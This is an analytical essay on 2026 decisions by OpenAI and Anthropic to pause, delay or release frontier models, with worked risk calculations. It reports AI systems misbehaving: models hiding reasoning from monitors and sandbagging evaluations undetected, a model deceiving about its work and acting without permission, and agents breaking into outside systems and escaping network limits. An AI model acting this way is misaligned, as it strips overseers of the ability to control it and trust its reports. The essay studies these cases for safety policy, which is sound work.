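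On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. Although it had only a few days of internal test results and the opinions of experts, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Work that met the controls could continue.

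Break-even analysis can justify such a rule. Suppose the stricter controls cost 2 units and would prevent an expected loss of 100 units if the model is Critical. They are worth having if the chance that it is Critical exceeds 2%. If early tests can only place that chance between 5% and 60%, the developer can still adopt the controls at once, because even the lowest estimate is above 2%. But that range is too wide to decide whether to abandon the model at a cost of 30 units, because the break-even probability would be 30%, which falls inside the range.

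In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people make biological and similar weapons. Taken literally, this standard would apply to every new model, since no test can prove that a capability is absent. The standard is useful only if the developer decides in advance which test results would rule the capability out. Otherwise, the developer can judge the doubt to be as large or small as it likes.

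### From suspicion to release

OpenAI spent the next 25 days gathering evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, Google Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer.

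On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, the first model to reach that level. It released Astra two days later. The framework allows a developer to release a Critical model only if it shows that its safeguards are strong enough. OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

Evidence on misuse included a test in which Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for Sol. If refusals were the only protection and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 different tricks would still have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also used automatic detectors and stricter limits for high-risk accounts.

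Astra might also attack something without anyone asking it to. To test this, OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks and an opportunity to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break in during 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result puts a likely upper limit on how often it would do this, but does not show that it never would.

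One result in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes the release harder to defend. Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI replied that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. That is reassuring about Astra's usual behaviour, but the test results mean that the release depends more on the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) and less on OpenAI's ability to catch it misbehaving.

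OpenAI released the model in stages. It first gave the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to more people working on defence. OpenAI can still withdraw the model, but that would not undo any attack that somebody has already built with it.

### Pauses after incidents

Most of OpenAI's other delays began after something went wrong. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), OpenAI described pausing internal access to a model that could work on one problem for a long time. The model had failed in ways existing tests did not cover. OpenAI built new tests from those failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

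That month, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week later. OpenAI then paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also stopped reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

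On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that its largest planned training run was still on hold while smaller runs provided more evidence of alignment. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place. OpenAI's statements about these pauses contain no estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The delay ended because containment had improved, which OpenAI could check without such an estimate.

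A single incident can justify a pause even if the earlier estimates were rough. Suppose a developer believes there is a 20% chance that its containment is inadequate, and that the chance of a breakout in any three months is 30% if containment is inadequate and 1% if it is adequate. After a breakout, the probability that containment is inadequate rises to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.008), or 88%. If the developer had started at 5%, the probability would still have risen to 61%. A developer can learn this way only if the first incident is small enough to survive.

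OpenAI also adopted a rule for unfinished investigations. If its monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule combines a deadline with a default, like the one proposed earlier for officials, and a false alarm does little harm because the work can restart. The monitoring is a larger burden, as OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing power needed for the model use it covers.

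In September, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and the Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI later said the pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). By November, OpenAI had concluded that it should train frontier models without live internet access (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

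OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, reported on 28 September, was separate from this pause. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

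This was an easier decision than releasing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could compare the new model directly with one that customers already had, and the new one was worse in ways that affected both safety and ordinary use. OpenAI also hoped to train later models from the same base, so it would not lose all the work.

### Anthropic's pledge and its later delays

Anthropic had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed that pledge in a version that took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's stated reason was that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

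Anthropic's old pledge required a pause whenever safeguards were missing, but under the new policy the company also has to judge how far ahead of its rivals it is. It justifies the change with a version of the "others will do it anyway" argument, which depends on whether rivals would respond to a pause and whether Anthropic's own models add a separate danger. In September, OpenAI made a promise closer to the old pledge, saying it would slow or stop systems it could not sufficiently safeguard if continuing would pose an unacceptable risk. OpenAI would also rely on its own judgment, since it decides what is unacceptable.

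Anthropic still paused some work after changing the policy. In August, it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining the next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data.

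The purpose of Anthropic's delay was to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic also began experimenting with a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable, except for safety and security research. Amodei wants a law that would require all frontier developers to wait 60 to 90 days.

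How much a waiting period reveals depends on how quickly problems appear. If testers find a particular fault at a constant average rate of once every 30 days, they have a 37% chance of finding it within 14 days, 86% within 60 days and 95% within 90. Testers could miss a fault that appears only after wide use, even if they waited 90 days.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because only the company knew the original date and decides when its safeguards are ready. Anthropic also kept releasing products, and it had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus. Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but outsiders still cannot tell whether the delay was long enough.

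### Requiring a case for safety

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Regulators in industries such as nuclear power have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use them to explain why a system does not pose an unacceptable risk, though somebody still has to decide what risk is acceptable.

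Under a capability threshold, a developer can usually continue until a test suggests danger. Requiring a safety case shifts the burden of proof, because the developer must give reviewers good evidence of safety before continuing. The developer must therefore pause while the analysis is unfinished, even if a threshold would let it continue.

OpenAI adopted part of this approach on 28 September, when it said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes them harder to write for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

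According to ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines recommend that several senior managers review each case and that any one of them be able to veto the training run. A run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time.

Giving each reviewer a veto makes the review stricter, but it also blocks more safe runs by mistake. If three reviewers would each notice a dangerous run 60% of the time, independently of one another, only 6.4% of dangerous runs would get past all three. If each would also wrongly block 10% of safe runs, together they would block 27%. Reviewers who work for the same company and read the same documents will share some mistakes, so more than 6.4% of dangerous runs would probably get through.

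A safety case can be useful even if its most important probability is unknown. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several arguments a developer could make, including that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it if it tried, and that it is trustworthy enough not to try. A developer that cannot estimate how often a model would try to escape can assume that it always tries, and then calculate how well the controls would work.

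Suppose that, in tests, at most 1 in 100 attempts to escape the sealed environment succeeds, and the monitors miss at most 1 escape in 10. If these protections fail independently and the model makes one attempt per run, at most 1 run in 1,000 ends in an unnoticed escape. Over 200 runs, the chance of at least one unnoticed escape is at most about 18%. But if the skill that gets a model out also lets it avoid the monitors, as many as 1 run in 100 could end in an unnoticed escape, and the chance over 200 runs could be as high as about 87%.

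OpenAI now has its strongest models try to break out of its containment, which provides good evidence for the first of these numbers only if the models try as hard as they can. Astra can underperform without detection when pushed to do so, which is a problem for the safety case as well as for monitoring. Because Astra is rated Critical, OpenAI also can't argue that it lacks dangerous cyber skills. As with the safety reports on particle colliders, the calculated limit has to allow for the possibility that the argument itself is wrong.

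### The public dispute over pacing

In July 2026, employees of the American frontier AI companies published an open letter, which more than 1,300 people eventually signed. Fist and Khan report that the signatories asked the government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The official accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic supported the letter.

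Supporters of pacing distinguished it from a pause. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a huge rocket engine that nobody can turn off. Another commentator in the same post had no idea how to measure the right speed limit. The AI Futures Project's options and the hardwired pause are more specific attempts to answer that question.

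Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. Progress had sped up because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and in the July attack on Hugging Face, a group of agents had worked together on harmful acts that nobody had requested. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast, and the attack does not establish how fast the danger will grow.

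Amodei thought that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks well enough for researchers to study these problems. Current models can, so he argued for acting now and believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In a later essay, he still called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

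The Financial Times columnist Martin Wolf argued that slowing down is rational because the risks are unknown, perhaps huge, and hard to contain. His argument holds without a forecast of when a disaster will happen, but only if the delay brings some benefit, since in the two-period example a pause without learning or preparation was worse than committing. Delay would bring that benefit if Amodei is right about how much researchers can learn from current models.

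Other people doubted that the danger was real or that the companies were sincere. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that sceptics saw Anthropic's earlier warnings as a business strategy. The computer scientist Mark Riedl accused the big companies of joining a "hype train", and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa saw no reason to expect a dramatic change. They spoke in June, before the Hugging Face attack, which is evidence that AI agents can behave dangerously but does not resolve their doubts about self-improvement.

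Anthropic's interests make outside checks more important. It went public on 19 November after raising $81.3 billion, and it could benefit from rules that slow its rivals. As at Asilomar, the people proposing limits wanted the work to continue. Their argument may still be right, and they can also lose money if a delay lets a rival catch up.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, objected to the leading company using its best model to build better ones while restricting others' access to it. He said that a company sincere about slowing self-improvement should give everyone else access to that model and stop using it for its own frontier research. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small step towards the second measure.

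The Internet Governance Project (2026) was concerned instead that a pause would require surveillance and control of computing worldwide. It argued that the hard part is getting rival states to commit to verification methods, so inventing the methods would not be enough.

Some critics wanted more caution than Amodei did. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objected that Amodei did not explain why he believed Anthropic could build advanced AI safely, or how it would find out if it couldn't. He wanted a better safety case and audits that could stop a company. He also asked whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined, since the objection about China would then not apply.

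On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed another approach in *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4, while a better model that gives it 1 in 2 has a perplexity of 2.

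Limits based on scores replace an unknown risk with something developers can measure, but the scores may measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing a limit.

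The US government refused to slow development. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's government criticised the proposal as part of a "Cold War playbook". Later that month, the White House and leading companies signed a voluntary accord that supported steps similar to outside evaluation. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither agreement required a developer to stop.

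### Estimates, gaps and events

The main decisions had different grounds, and the delays ended for different reasons.

| Decision in 2026 | Main ground | What could continue | What ended the delay, or would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter controls on Astra | A missing estimate | Work that met the controls | Stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI's summer training pause | An incident and a suspected capability | Smaller training runs | New security requirements |
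| OpenAI's September pause | An incident | Work outside the paused activities | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Test results | Use of GPT-6 Astra | A better successor |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Its view of its own readiness | Smaller research and product releases | Satisfactory progress by January |
| US refusal to slow down | A forecast about the race | All development | There was no delay |

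OpenAI based its decision to release GPT-6 Astra on estimates of the model's capability and of how well some safeguards worked. It then had to judge whether the remaining risk was acceptable. This judgement was the weakest part of the decision because OpenAI's tests could not measure that risk as a whole.

Only one of these steps, the stricter controls of 7 August, was a direct response to the lack of an estimate. It was a good response because OpenAI gave up much less by tightening controls than it would have by abandoning the model, and it could relax the controls later. Incidents led to broader pauses, but OpenAI learned that its containment was inadequate only after a security failure.

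Anthropic's removal of its pledge and the US government's refusal both depended on what rivals would do, and nobody had a reliable estimate of that either. A government that rejects a slowdown because the danger is unproved should apply the same standard of proof to its claim that slowing down would lose the AI race.
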